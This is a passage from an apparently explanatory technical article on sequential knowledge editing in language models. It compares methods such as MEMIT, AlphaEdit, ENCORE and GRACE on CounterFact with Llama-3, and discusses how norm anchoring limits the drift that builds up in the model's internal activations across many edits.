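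The exact length matters little. Changing it from 4.6 to 6.0 altered the score after 4,000 edits by less than one point. Anchoring didn't weaken single edits, which succeeded 98.2 per cent of the time with MEMIT whether or not the target was rescaled. With anchoring, MEMIT collapsed on Llama-3 at 1,500 edits instead of 400, and AlphaEdit didn't collapse at all in a run of 20,877 edits. Adding anchoring to ENCORE raised its final score on the Wikidata stream from 3.8 to 63.5 per cent.

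The order of edits can still matter. MEMIT with anchoring scored 68.6 after 1,000 edits when the edits that need the largest changes came first, compared with 80.3 in the usual order.

### Restoring the approximation or limiting displacement

The table compares these methods' scores, in per cent, on CounterFact with Llama-3. The last column shows how often the model still prefers the true answer for a neighbouring fact, such as the location of another building after an edit to a fact about the Space Needle. The rows come from different experiments, and some applied edits in batches.

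| Method | Edits | New facts | Rephrased | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 0 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 89.8 |
| MEMIT | 20,877 | 51.0 | 51.0 | 49.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 20,877 | 66.3 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| ENCORE | 10,000 | 92.0 | 84.4 | 57.0 |
| MEMIT with REVIVE | 10,000 | 95.6 | 84.6 | 62.2 |
| AlphaEdit with norm anchoring | 20,877 | 98.0 | 82.7 | 60.4 |
| GRACE | 10,000 | 99.1 | 10.2 | 88.4 |

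The remedies do not restore the approximation behind the edits. If they did, outputs for old keys would barely change and the last column would stay near 90, but the best results for edited weights are close to 60. With norm anchoring, the score falls about three quarters of the way from the original model's score to the 50 per cent that a ruined model gets. A single MEMIT edit lowers the score by only about a point, so most of the loss builds up over the sequence of edits.

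These remedies mainly limit displacement. This is still useful because every edit relies on statistics of the key vectors $k$ from the original model, which describe the edited model only while its internal activations remain similar. After 500 MEMIT edits, the activations for 1,000 unrelated prompts had shifted and spread out widely, but with norm anchoring they stayed close to their original distribution. Editors could check more directly whether the statistics still apply by estimating $\mathbb E[kk^{\top}]$ again in the edited model and comparing it with the original.

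GRACE avoids displacement by storing new facts outside the weights and inserting them when an input matches. It preserves neighbouring facts almost perfectly but works on only 10 per cent of rephrased prompts. Keys for similar subjects and phrasings overlap, so edits that apply beyond their exact wording may unavoidably cause some loss on neighbouring facts.

Solving for all the edits together comes closer to restoring the approximation, because it finds the true least-squares solution for the original keys and targets. Liu, Liu and colleagues used this approach with AlphaEdit's formula to make 10,000 edits to Llama-3. The model's first choice was correct for 20.8 per cent of neighbouring facts, compared with 21.6 per cent for GRACE. The gap is small, but the same edited model could still do much worse on the test in the table, which only compares the true answer with the edited one, because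 the facts that a model already gets right as its first choice are probably the hardest to dislodge.
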